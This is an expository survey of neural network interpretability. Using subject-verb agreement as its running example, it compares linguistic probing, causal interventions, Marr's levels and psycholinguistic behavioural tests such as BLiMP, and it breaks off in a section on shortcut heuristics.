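# Rival standards of explanation in neural network interpretability: linguistics, causal inference and neuroscience

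## Neural networks and three traditions of studying them

Neural network interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes gradually until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers choose the design and the training goal, but they do not write the procedure that the trained network follows. Billions of weights may contribute to a single output. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook argue that researchers do best to investigate such systems as biologists investigate organisms.

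Researchers from natural language processing (which draws on linguistics), causal inference and neuroscience have shaped the subject, and they brought different standards of explanation. A standard of explanation is the test that a research tradition requires an account of a network to pass. One researcher accepts an account once it shows that the network's internal numbers contain a piece of grammatical information. Another wants to change those numbers and check that the output changes as the account predicts. A third may ask how well the account predicts the network's responses to new inputs. An account can pass one of these tests and fail the others, so researchers can agree on every measurement of a network and still disagree about whether anyone has explained it.

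### How a language model predicts the next word

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies one variety, in which each position can use only the text before it, as the standard design behind GPT, Gemini and Claude.

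Take the text "The keys to the cabinet", and suppose that each word is one token. The model first looks up each token in a learned table and replaces it with an embedding, which is a list of numbers (a vector). From then on every position in the text has a vector of its own, and the model passes it through a stack of layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the work of one layer as a sum:

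hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Aₗ + Fₗ

Here hₗ is the vector at one position after layer l, Aₗ is what the layer's attention heads add, and Fₗ is what its feed-forward block adds. Engineers call the running total hₗ the residual stream. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer computes for a given input.

Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, and the weights add up to one. The head then combines information from these positions according to the weights and adds the result to the current position's vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) splits each head into two learned parts, one that determines which positions receive weight and one that determines what information the head moves.

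The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, which gives the activation of one neuron. Every neuron has a fixed output vector, and the block scales that vector by the neuron's activation and adds it to the stream.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the logit of token i. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about seven times as probable, since exp(2) is roughly 7.4. Because the layers only add to the stream, researchers can also estimate how much each head or block contributed to a given logit.

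### Three questions about one sentence

"The keys to the cabinet open the door" is a simple test of subject-verb agreement in English. The present-tense verb "open" has to agree with the plural subject "keys", not with the singular "cabinet" next to it. Linguists call a noun in the position of "cabinet" an agreement attractor. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference in Human Sentence Processing* (2023) recounts a 1991 finding by Bock and Miller that speakers who heard "the key to the cabinets" sometimes wrongly continued with "are".

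For a language model, the task is to give "open" a higher probability than "opens". The prediction comes from the vector at the position of "cabinet", which started out as the embedding of a singular noun. Only attention moves information between positions, so any information about the plural "keys" must have reached that position through attention heads, either directly or through the words in between.

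Whether an activation correlates with plural subjects is an observational question. To answer it, a researcher runs the model on many sentences, records the activations just before the verb, and looks for a pattern that differs between singular and plural subjects. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, did this for six language models ranging from 124 million to 32 billion weights. In each, he found a single direction among the activations, and an activation's position along it tracked how far the model favored plural verbs over singular ones.

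An interventional question is whether changing the activation changes the verb. In interpretability, an intervention is a change made inside the network while it runs. Schiffman flipped the activations to the opposite side of that direction. For the prompt "The key next to the cabinets", which has a singular subject and a plural attractor, the probability of "is" fell from 0.51 to 0.01 and that of "are" rose from 0.06 to 0.75. The flip also reversed the preference across his other prompts, in all six models. This is good evidence that the direction affects the verb. It is weaker evidence about how the models work out which noun is the subject, because the effect was strongest in late layers, where the models may already have identified it.

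Correlation alone would not have predicted this success. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, imagine someone throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word they spell from the ripples, but the pond does not use the word. Schiffman found a milder version of the problem in a different task, where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Schiffman could read which name the model would give from a single direction in its activations, but pushing the activations along that direction alone did not reliably change the name.

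A counterfactual question concerns a sentence that already exists. Suppose a model has written "The keys to the cabinet open the door". Would it have written "opens" if the activation had carried a singular subject at that moment? Simply running the altered model can't answer this, because models usually sample tokens at random, and a different output could come from the new random draw. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) separate the effect of the alteration from the effect of chance. They treat sampling as adding random noise to the model's logits and choosing the token with the highest total. They then infer noise that could have produced the original sentence and reuse it to generate the sentence again with the altered model.

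An invented example shows the difference this makes. Suppose the intervention swaps the logits of "open" and "opens", from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3. If the noise added 0.2 to "open" and 0.5 to "opens", the original model writes "open" (3.2 against 1.5) and the altered one writes "opens" (1.2 against 3.5). If the noise added 2.6 and 0.1, both models write "open", because "open" still leads by 3.6 to 3.1 after the swap. The intervention makes "opens" more likely on average but doesn't change the sentence in the second case.

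The method depends on an assumption about the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two descriptions of a model can predict the same effect for every possible intervention but differ on individual sentences, so no number of experiments can distinguish them. This is less of a problem when the question is only about probabilities. A network computes the same probabilities whenever it receives the same input, and a researcher can run it with and without the change, whereas a doctor cannot observe the same patient both treated and untreated under identical conditions.

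These questions are the three rungs of the causal ladder, an ordering that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised. Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) named the rungs seeing, doing and imagining, and *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) cites a theorem that evidence from a lower rung does not in general answer a question on a higher one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the ladder to sort what researchers may claim about a network. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests, but the same distinctions apply to verbs. A correlation entitles a researcher to say that the subject's number is decodable at a layer, meaning that one can recover it from the activations there, but not that the layer computes it. The activations might, for instance, reflect the number of the first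 noun in the sentence, which in "The keys to the cabinet" is also the subject. A sentence such as "Under the papers the key is hard to find" would distinguish the two, because its first noun is plural and its subject is singular. A successful intervention shows that the change alters the verb under the conditions tested, but not that the researcher has found the only mechanism or that the effect will hold for other kinds of sentence.

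### Marr's levels of analysis

Pearl's ladder sorts questions by the evidence they need, whereas the neuroscientist David Marr sorted them by what they are about. In 1982 he proposed three levels at which to study any system that processes information: the computational level (what problem it solves, and what an ideal solution would be), the algorithmic level (which representations and steps it uses) and the implementation level (how a physical system carries out those steps). In one of his examples, a cash register, the computational level is addition, which is why the order in which items are entered does not affect the total. At the algorithmic level, the register could use any of several procedures for adding, and at the implementation level, either gears or a chip could carry out that procedure.

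The list of levels took some time to settle. In the 1970s, Marr and Poggio listed four levels in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*. Poggio later recalled that they had started with the organism's behavior at the top, and that Marr insisted on replacing it with computation. After that change, the top level described the problem a system solves rather than its visible behavior.

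Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to language models, and the example sentence shows how the levels differ. At the computational level, one might say that the model makes verbs agree with their subjects. One might also say that it predicts the next token, since training rewards only that, and agreement is useful only as far as it helps with prediction. The second description can help explain the model's errors. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in text. This explanation doesn't require looking inside the network. At the algorithmic level, the model might store the number of the first noun, or it might identify the subject from the structure of the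 phrase. Both procedures give "open" here. At the implementation level, the question is which heads and neurons carry out the procedure.

Marr's levels require some care when applied to trained networks. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) observes that without interpretation the levels apply only trivially, because calling a network's vectors the representations and its whole calculation the algorithm teaches us nothing. Confusion between levels has also produced apparent contradictions. Several groups studied small networks that do clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after a fixed maximum, and disagreed about whether such networks all learn the same solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) traces much of the disagreement to the level of description, since networks with different circuits can share a more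 abstract solution. Researchers also differ on which level some methods belong to. Ku and colleagues list the geometry of activations under implementation, while *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) puts the geometry of neural populations under the algorithm.

### Mechanisms and interventions

Interpretability researchers often draw on two accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science, one of which is the interventionist account. For Woodward (1997), an explanation has to answer "what if things had been different" questions by showing how the outcome would change if the conditions changed. On this view, X is a direct cause of Y when some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, with everything else held fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and manipulability* (2008) describes the wider family of theories,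 which treat causes as means of manipulating effects, and also discusses Pearl's work.

On the mechanistic account, an explanation describes how organized parts produce a phenomenon. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities, organized such that they are productive of regular changes". A mechanistic explanation of the verb in the example sentence would identify the components involved, describe what each contributes (one might carry the plural from "keys" to a later position, another might raise the logit of "open"), and show how their arrangement produces the verb. According to Kästner and Crook, life scientists develop such explanations by breaking a capacity into sub-functions, assigning each one to a part of the system, and then putting the pieces back together to see whether the whole works as described.

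How small the parts should be depends on the purpose of the explanation. Biologists explain behavior by the firing of neurons, and the firing of neurons by the opening of ion channels. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) infer from this, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, that no single level is uniquely "mechanistic", a term whose meaning researchers dispute.

The two accounts are compatible, since altering one part at a time is the usual way to learn what it contributes. They can still lead to different judgments of the same result. Schiffman's direction can be used to answer a "what if" question about verbs very well, and an interventionist could count that as at least a partial explanation. A mechanist would want to know what determines the activation's position along the direction. Schiffman himself calls necessity, sufficiency and control "an incomplete vocabulary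 for describing mechanism in a complex system".

### Three traditions

Researchers in the first tradition trained in linguistics, natural language processing or psycholinguistics, the experimental study of how people handle language. They typically ask whether a network has learned the structure of sentences or only which words tend to occur together. Subject-verb agreement suits this question because the verb depends on the structure of the phrase. According to *Under the Hood* (2018), a model must detect the subject's number, store it, and match the right noun to the right verb. The evidence is typically a set of carefully matched sentences, or a demonstration that the relevant grammatical property is present in the activations. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, applied tests of agreement with attractors to an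 earlier type of network, using sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) passes a model on an item only if it prefers the right verb in both the singular and the plural version, so a model that always favors plural verbs fails. *Learning from Context* (2026) still uses this design, changing only "key" to "keys" in "The key near the cabinets is still here" and checking whether the preferred verb changes too.

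Researchers in causal inference come from statistics, computer science and philosophy, and they learned their methods on problems where correlations mislead, such as judging a medical treatment from patient records. They typically ask how a specified change would affect the output and which rival explanations the evidence has not ruled out. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state, for every claim about a network, the exact quantity it concerns, the kind of intervention that would reveal that quantity, and the hypotheses that the data cannot distinguish. Typical evidence in this tradition is a controlled intervention on activations whose result an explicit causal model predicted in advance. If a linguist found that activations contain information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, these researchers would take that as a reason to begin the experiment.

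Neuroscientists learned to explain a system that they did not design and could not fully record. They ask what a cell or a population of cells responds to, which region a capacity depends on, and how well a model predicts responses to a new stimulus. Their evidence includes recordings from single neurons, brain scans, and experimental damage or stimulation, such as optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically modified neurons. These methods all have counterparts in neural networks, where measurement is far easier because a researcher with the weights can read every activation without noise and undo every intervention. Ku and colleagues note that the weights of many leading systems are unavailable outside the companies that created them, and outsiders can often study only the behavior of those systems.

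## Probing activations for linguistic structure

Many researchers in natural language processing used categories and relations already established in linguistics to study what language models had learned. By their standard, people understand a network to the extent that they can locate these categories and relations in its activations. For example, a good account of how a network processes "The keys to the cabinet open the door" would identify the layers from which one can recover that "keys" is a plural noun and the subject of "open".

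The case for this standard is strong. Activations are lists of numbers that researchers have to interpret, and grammar provides descriptions that linguists developed independently of any network. The same descriptions also apply to networks of very different designs, so researchers can use them to compare those networks.

Researchers usually use a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from activations. They run the network on sentences that people have annotated for grammar, record the activations without changing the network's weights, and train the probe to predict the annotations. The probe's accuracy on new sentences measures how well the property can be decoded from the activations.

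### Sentence vectors and translation systems

Researchers first used simple classifiers to recover properties such as tense and grammatical number from word vectors, which assign each word the same list of numbers wherever it occurs. Hewitt and Liang (2019) write in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that Ettinger and colleagues and Shi and colleagues independently extended the method to the intermediate layers of language networks in 2016.

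In the same year, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, stated the basic premise that if researchers cannot train a classifier to predict a property of a sentence from its vector, the vector does not encode that property, or not in a useful way. They tested sentence embeddings, which represent a whole sentence as a single vector. With embeddings from a recurrent network (one that processes a text word by word) trained to reproduce its input, a classifier placed sentences in the correct one of eight length ranges 82% to 87% of the time. Always guessing the most common range would have been correct 20% of the time.

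Adi and colleagues' premise concerns what a classifier's failure shows, but its success turned out to be harder to interpret. They also tested plain averages of a sentence's word vectors. An average ignores word order, yet a classifier could use it to tell which of two words came first 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They suggested that some words tend to come before others in English. If so, the classifier was relying partly on facts about English rather than on information in the vector about that sentence.

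In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (2017), Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues trained a translation system, froze its weights, and then trained a classifier to predict each word's part of speech from the system's activations. In two-layer systems, the classifier did better with the first layer's activations than with the second's, although adding the second layer improved the translations. They concluded that lower layers deal more with the structure of words and higher ones more with meaning. They also trained a network to copy Arabic sentences. It copied them almost perfectly, but its activations were worse for predicting parts of speech than those of the translation systems. A network can therefore preserve a sentence very well without making its parts of speech easy to predict from its activations.

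### The structural probe

In 2018, Conneau and colleagues used a sentence's vector to predict the depth of its parse tree. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019), Hewitt and Manning asked whether activations contain the whole tree.

A dependency tree links each word to the word that it depends on. In the example, "keys" and "door" attach to "open", and "cabinet" attaches to "keys". The distance between two words is the number of links, or edges, on the path between them. "Keys" and "open" are four words apart but one edge apart, while "cabinet" and "open" are adjacent in the sentence but two edges apart, or three in Hewitt and Manning's annotation scheme, which puts "to" between "keys" and "cabinet". Hewitt and Manning point out that tree distance could explain agreement, because the verb is closer to its subject than to any attractor. *A Tale of a Probe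 and a Parser* (2020) proves that the distances determine everything about the tree except the direction of its edges.

The probe is a matrix, B, which converts each word's activation h into a new vector Bh. The predicted distance between words i and j is the squared straight-line distance between their new vectors:

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Hewitt and Manning adjusted B to bring these predictions as close as possible to the number of edges between each pair of words in a large set of annotated sentences. They used the same B for every sentence, so the method tests whether one part of the activation space encodes trees in general.

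To illustrate what B does, suppose each activation has three numbers, with "keys" at (0, 0, 5), "cabinet" at (0, 1, 4) and "open" at (1, 0, −2). The squared distance from "open" is 50 for "keys" and 38 for "cabinet", so the attractor is closer to the verb than the subject is. If training finds a B that discards the third number, which might encode something unrelated to grammar, the squared distances become 1 between "keys" and "open", 1 between "keys" and "cabinet", and 2 between "cabinet" and "open", as in the tree. Squared distances suit trees because each edge can have its own perpendicular direction, so the squared lengths along a path add up by Pythagoras' theorem.

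Hewitt and Manning turned the predicted distances into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. They then calculated the undirected unlabeled attachment score, which is the share of the correct edges that the tree contained, ignoring direction. The example has eight words and therefore seven edges. If the probe placed "cabinet" too close to "open", the spanning tree might link those two and omit the edge between "keys" and "open". The score would still be six out of seven, or 86%, although agreement depends on the missing edge.

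Since distances do not show which word in a linked pair depends on the other, Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix so that the squared length of each converted vector matched the word's depth in the tree. The shallowest word should be the root, "open" in the example. They tested both probes on newspaper sentences, using activations from ELMo, a recurrent language model, and BERT, a transformer.

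| Source of the word vectors | Edges recovered (%) | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No vectors: each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's input vectors, without context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| Weighted average of the sentence's input vectors | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| Untrained recurrent layer on the input vectors | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

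Nearly half of the edges join neighboring words, so the most informative comparison is between the trained networks and the untrained layer, which had the same capacity as ELMo's first layer but had learned nothing about how words combine. The trained networks scored at least 17 points higher, which is good evidence that training made trees easier to recover. The trees also occupied only a small part of the activation space. Increasing B's output beyond 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further gain, although ELMo's and BERT-large's activations have 1,024.

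These results do not show how a model chooses a verb. ELMo and BERT use the words on each side of a position, so the verb was already part of the input when Hewitt and Manning recorded the activations. Hewitt acknowledges this in his walk-through, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*. It includes four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe kept the subject and verb close together in all four, though it made other mistakes, such as attaching "the" to a verb. Hewitt adds that a probe can only show whether a model encodes something in a form that this probe can extract.

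### Which layers hold which information

Researchers can train a probe on each layer to map where different kinds of information become available. Tenney and colleagues did this for BERT in 2019. They found that information became available in roughly the order in which engineers used to arrange separate language-processing programs: parts of speech, syntactic structure, names of people and places, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). If this order holds for a sentence in which "keys" is the subject of "open", a probe could recover that "keys" is a noun at an earlier layer than that it is the subject.

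The order holds on average over many sentences, but in individual sentences the probes' answers about simple properties often changed in later layers, once information about the wider context was available. The map is also accurate only if probe scores fairly measure what each layer contains, which researchers in this tradition soon questioned.

### Whether a probe finds structure or learns it

One reason for doubt was a 2018 finding by Zhang and Bowman, recounted by Hewitt and Liang, that probes predicted parts of speech almost as well from the activations of untrained recurrent networks as from those of trained ones.

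Suppose a probe labels "keys" as a plural noun. The activation might encode that category, or it might only identify the word, in which case the probe could learn from its own training data that "keys" is usually a plural noun. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure how well a probe can learn tags this way. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags used in the real task, so "keys" might be tagged as an adverb wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

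On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe can memorize almost any set of labels, so its high accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about the activations. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer to 10 units, accuracy fell to 80.6% on the random tags but by only 0.1 points on the real ones.

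Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognize from the first layer, which may account for its small lead in accuracy.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues rejected the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorizing. They argued that memorizing words is part of knowing a language, and that a control task gives a word the same tag everywhere, although a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. Control tasks and other tests can also rank probes differently. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that ranked as the least selective on a control task but the most selective on another test.

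Pimentel and colleagues had a more fundamental objection too. If probing is meant to measure how much information activations contain about grammar, the natural quantity is mutual information, which is the reduction in uncertainty about one thing that comes from knowing another. Let S be a sentence, T a grammatical label and R the activations that a network computes from S. Processing a sentence cannot add information about its grammar, so R has at most as much as S. But two different sentences will practically never produce identical activations, so one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from them, and R must also have at least as much as S. It follows that

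I(T; R) = I(T; S)

where I stands for mutual information. The activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, whatever the network has learned. The argument applies equally to an untrained network, provided that it gives different sentences different activations, which helps explain why probes do well on such networks. Pimentel and colleagues inferred that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about the network. They also recommended always using the most accurate probe available, since any weaker one underestimates the information.

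Their experiments compared a multilingual version of BERT with word vectors that ignore context. In English, the grammatical relation between two linked words had 4.48 bits of uncertainty, which the context-free vectors reduced to 1.00 bit and BERT's activations to 0.45. This difference, about 12% of the original uncertainty, was the largest for any language tested. On parts of speech, BERT did better than the context-free vectors in only five of the eleven languages.

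The theorem is sound under its assumptions, but it applies to probes of unlimited power. A network's next layer is a fixed and fairly simple function that can use only what it can extract from the current activations, so the form of the information matters as well as its amount. For example, Belinkov and colleagues' copying network kept nearly everything in a sentence but still made parts of speech harder to predict. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that activations may make grammar easier to extract, and urged researchers to define "ease of extraction" rigorously.

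Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offered one way to measure it. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she must send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. With 45 possible tags, each label costs about 5.5 bits if they have no probe. If they share a probe that gives the correct tag a probability of 0.95, it costs about 0.07 bits. Bob has to get the probe from somewhere, though, so the total, called the description length, includes the cost of the probe:

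description length = bits for the probe + bits for the labels, given the probe

Alternatively, Alice can send a few labels without compression. Both of them then train the same probe on those labels and use it to compress the next batch, and so on. Activations score better under this method if a probe can learn the labels from few examples. The two versions gave similar results in Voita and Titov's experiments.

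Voita and Titov tested their measure, description length, on Hewitt and Liang's control task. On ELMo's input vectors, a probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so accuracy wrongly favored the random tags. Description length favored the real tags, which took 163 kilobits to send, while the random ones took 267. On ELMo's first layer, the real tags took 85 kilobits and the random ones 470. Description length was also more stable. Changing only the random seed used in training reversed the ranking of ELMo's two upper layers by accuracy but not by description length. The measure still depends on the choice of labels and probe type, and a short description does not establish that the network uses the information. Testing that requires interventions.

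### Probes in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since adapted the structural probe to large language models and to finer grammatical questions. The original probe places "keys" and "door" at the same distance from "open", so it cannot tell the subject from the object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) addresses this with a "polar probe", and *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) uses both the structural and polar probes. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) reports a separate score for each type of grammatical relation, so researchers can check how well a layer encodes a particular relation, such as the link between verb and subject, without relying on an average over all edges.

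Researchers have also used the structural probe to test linguists' theories. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trains a probe on ordinary dependency trees at every layer of a model. It then compares the predicted distances between corresponding words in different English constructions to test an account from Minimalism, a research program in grammatical theory that Noam Chomsky began.

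Control tasks remain a common check. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies one to part-of-speech tagging. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, presents selectivity as a way to interpret high probe accuracy.

The method has spread beyond grammar. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

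## Behavioral tests taken from psycholinguistics

Probing requires access to a network's activations and a second model to read them. Other researchers in natural language processing borrowed behavioral tests from psycholinguistics. Nobody can read a speaker's grammar directly from the brain, so linguists infer it from controlled behavior, above all from native speakers' judgments of whether a sentence is acceptable. The researchers who adopted these tests for neural networks hold that a network knows a grammatical rule if its behavior follows the rule in tests that exclude other explanations, and that claims about its internals have to fit that behavior. If a probe could detect from a model's activations that "keys" is plural, but the model kept writing "The keys to the cabinet opens the door", they would doubt that the model had learned agreement.

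The standard also has practical advantages. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen point out in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) that the same test sentences work for a neural network and for a program with handwritten rules. Behavioral tests require no trained probe, so researchers don't have to work out whether the probe or the network learned the grammar.

### Minimal pairs and surprisal

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in the feature under test, one acceptable and one not. For example, "The keys to the cabinet open the door" is paired with "The keys to the cabinet opens the door". A language model's probability for a sentence is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each word given the words before it. The researcher computes this product for both sentences and counts the model as correct on the pair if the acceptable sentence is more probable. The words up to "cabinet"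 contribute equally to both products.

Researchers can also make the comparison at a single word, using surprisal:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | the words before w)

Psycholinguists often time how long people spend on each word, and readers tend to slow down at words they did not expect. Researchers can run the same experiments on a network by replacing reading time with surprisal, which is higher for less probable words. A word the model gives a probability of 0.02 has a surprisal of about 5.6 bits, and one it gives 0.005 has about 7.6. *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2019) used such experiments to test whether four models keep track of the grammatical state of an unfinished sentence. Recurrent networks trained on large amounts of text did so about as well as a network trained on a small collection of parsed sentences. A recurrent network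 trained on only that small collection did so weakly or not at all.

### Agreement across intervening nouns

In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with present-tense verbs. They trained a small recurrent network on 9% of them to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural from the words before it. The network was wrong in only 0.83% of the test sentences. But a network that received only the common nouns, in order, was wrong in only 4.2%, because the subject is usually close to its verb. A low overall error rate was therefore weak evidence of grammatical knowledge.

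Sentences with attractors were more informative. When the last noun before the verb differed in number from the subject, the error rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones. A network that copied the number of the nearest noun would have got all of these sentences wrong. With four attractors the error rate was 17.6%, against as much as 84% for the networks that saw only nouns. The full network had evidently learned something about structure, though it relied heavily on grammatical words. In sentences with one attractor inside a relative clause, its error rate was 9.9% when a word such as "that" introduced the clause and 25% when no such word did, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill".

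This network had received the correct verb number during training, which language models do not. Linzen and colleagues also trained another network only to predict the next word. Its error rate was 6.78% overall, and it did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A Google language model with about a billion weights had an error rate of 28.5% on sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that word prediction alone does not teach agreement.

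Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, reached a more favorable conclusion with a stricter test. They noticed that a network could choose the right verb in "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" simply because dogs bark and neighborhoods do not. To remove such clues, they took sentences in which at least three words separated the two agreeing words, and replaced every content word with a random word of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", where "finds" still has to match "stays". They compared a recurrent language model with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from statistics on sequences of up to five words.

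| Language | Recurrent model, original sentences (%) | Recurrent model, nonsense (%) | 5-gram model, nonsense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1 | 85.5 | 52.8 |
| English | 81.0 | 74.1 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 94.7 | 80.8 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 96.1 | 88.8 | 56.8 |

Italian speakers scored 94.5% on the original sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense sentences in the same test, about three points above the model on each. The English figures are less reliable because they rest on 41 original sentences of two types. On the 2016 test sentences, the new language model was nearly as accurate as the earlier network trained on labeled verbs. Gulordava and colleagues attributed this to careful tuning, though they did not establish which differences mattered. The earlier failure therefore had more to do with the particular models than with a limit on what word prediction can teach.

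### The construction of BLiMP

These studies tested few grammatical rules, and their methods differed. In 2018, Marvin and Linzen wrote templates for what they called targeted syntactic evaluation, which compares a model's scores for two forms of a word in sentences built to isolate one ability. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) gives "The customer that hates the dancer laughs" as an example of one agreement template.

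*BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), extended the approach to much more of English grammar. It contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, grouped into 12 phenomena, including subject-verb agreement and others that involve reflexive pronouns, quantifiers and question formation. Linguists wrote a template for each set, and a program filled it from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items with grammatical annotations. Twenty people then judged five pairs from each set, and the team kept a set only if the majority chose the intended sentence in at least four of the five. Only two sets failed. The majority agreed with the intended answers 96.4% of the time, and individual judges 88.6%.

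GPT-2, a transformer from 2019, scored 81.5% and a 5-gram model scored 61.2%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-2 nearly matched individual people on subject-verb agreement (89.0% against 90.9%) but scored far below them on island effects (70.6% against 84.9%), which are limits on where a question word can come from. It scored 22 points lower on pairs with an attractor, such as "The sisters of Cheryl bake" and "The sisters of Cheryl bakes", than on pairs without one.

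These agreement scores are now out of date. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) includes subject-verb agreement only as a control because current models already handle it well. The same paper notes that MultiBLiMP covers 101 languages but tests only subject-verb agreement.

BLiMP compares the probabilities of whole sentences, which sometimes gives a different result from comparing the verbs. Suppose that the model with probabilities of 0.02 for "open" and 0.005 for "opens" gave "the door" a probability of 0.1 after "open" and 0.5 after "opens". Leaving out the shared words, the acceptable sentence would score 0.002 and the unacceptable one 0.0025, so the model would fail the pair despite giving the right verb a higher probability. Warstadt and colleagues saw signs of this in Transformer-XL, which did much worse on agreement when they scored whole sentences.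 Averaged over many sets, the two methods gave similar results.

Another weakness is the use of templates to generate sentences. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes BLiMP's sentences for low structural diversity and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues reasonably answered the complaint about meaning by noting that only the difference between the two sentences in a pair affects the score. "Sam ran around some glaciers" is odd, but so is its unacceptable partner. The lack of diversity is more serious, because a model might learn to handle the few sentence structures that a template produces without learning the rule. Newer sets still use templates, including PoSH-Bench, a set of 4,500 pairs that *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) describes.

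### Passing a test by a shortcut

The network that saw only nouns used a shortcut that often worked on ordinary sentences. McCoy and colleagues studied the same problem in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that models answered yes whenever the second sentence reused words from the first, repeated an unbroken stretch of it, or repeated one of its complete phrases. A model that looked only for unbroken stretches would infer "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced", much as a careless speaker might make "open" agree with "cabinet". The standard training set did little to discourage these shortcuts. Relying on reused words gave the right answer in 2,158 of its examples and the wrong one in 261.

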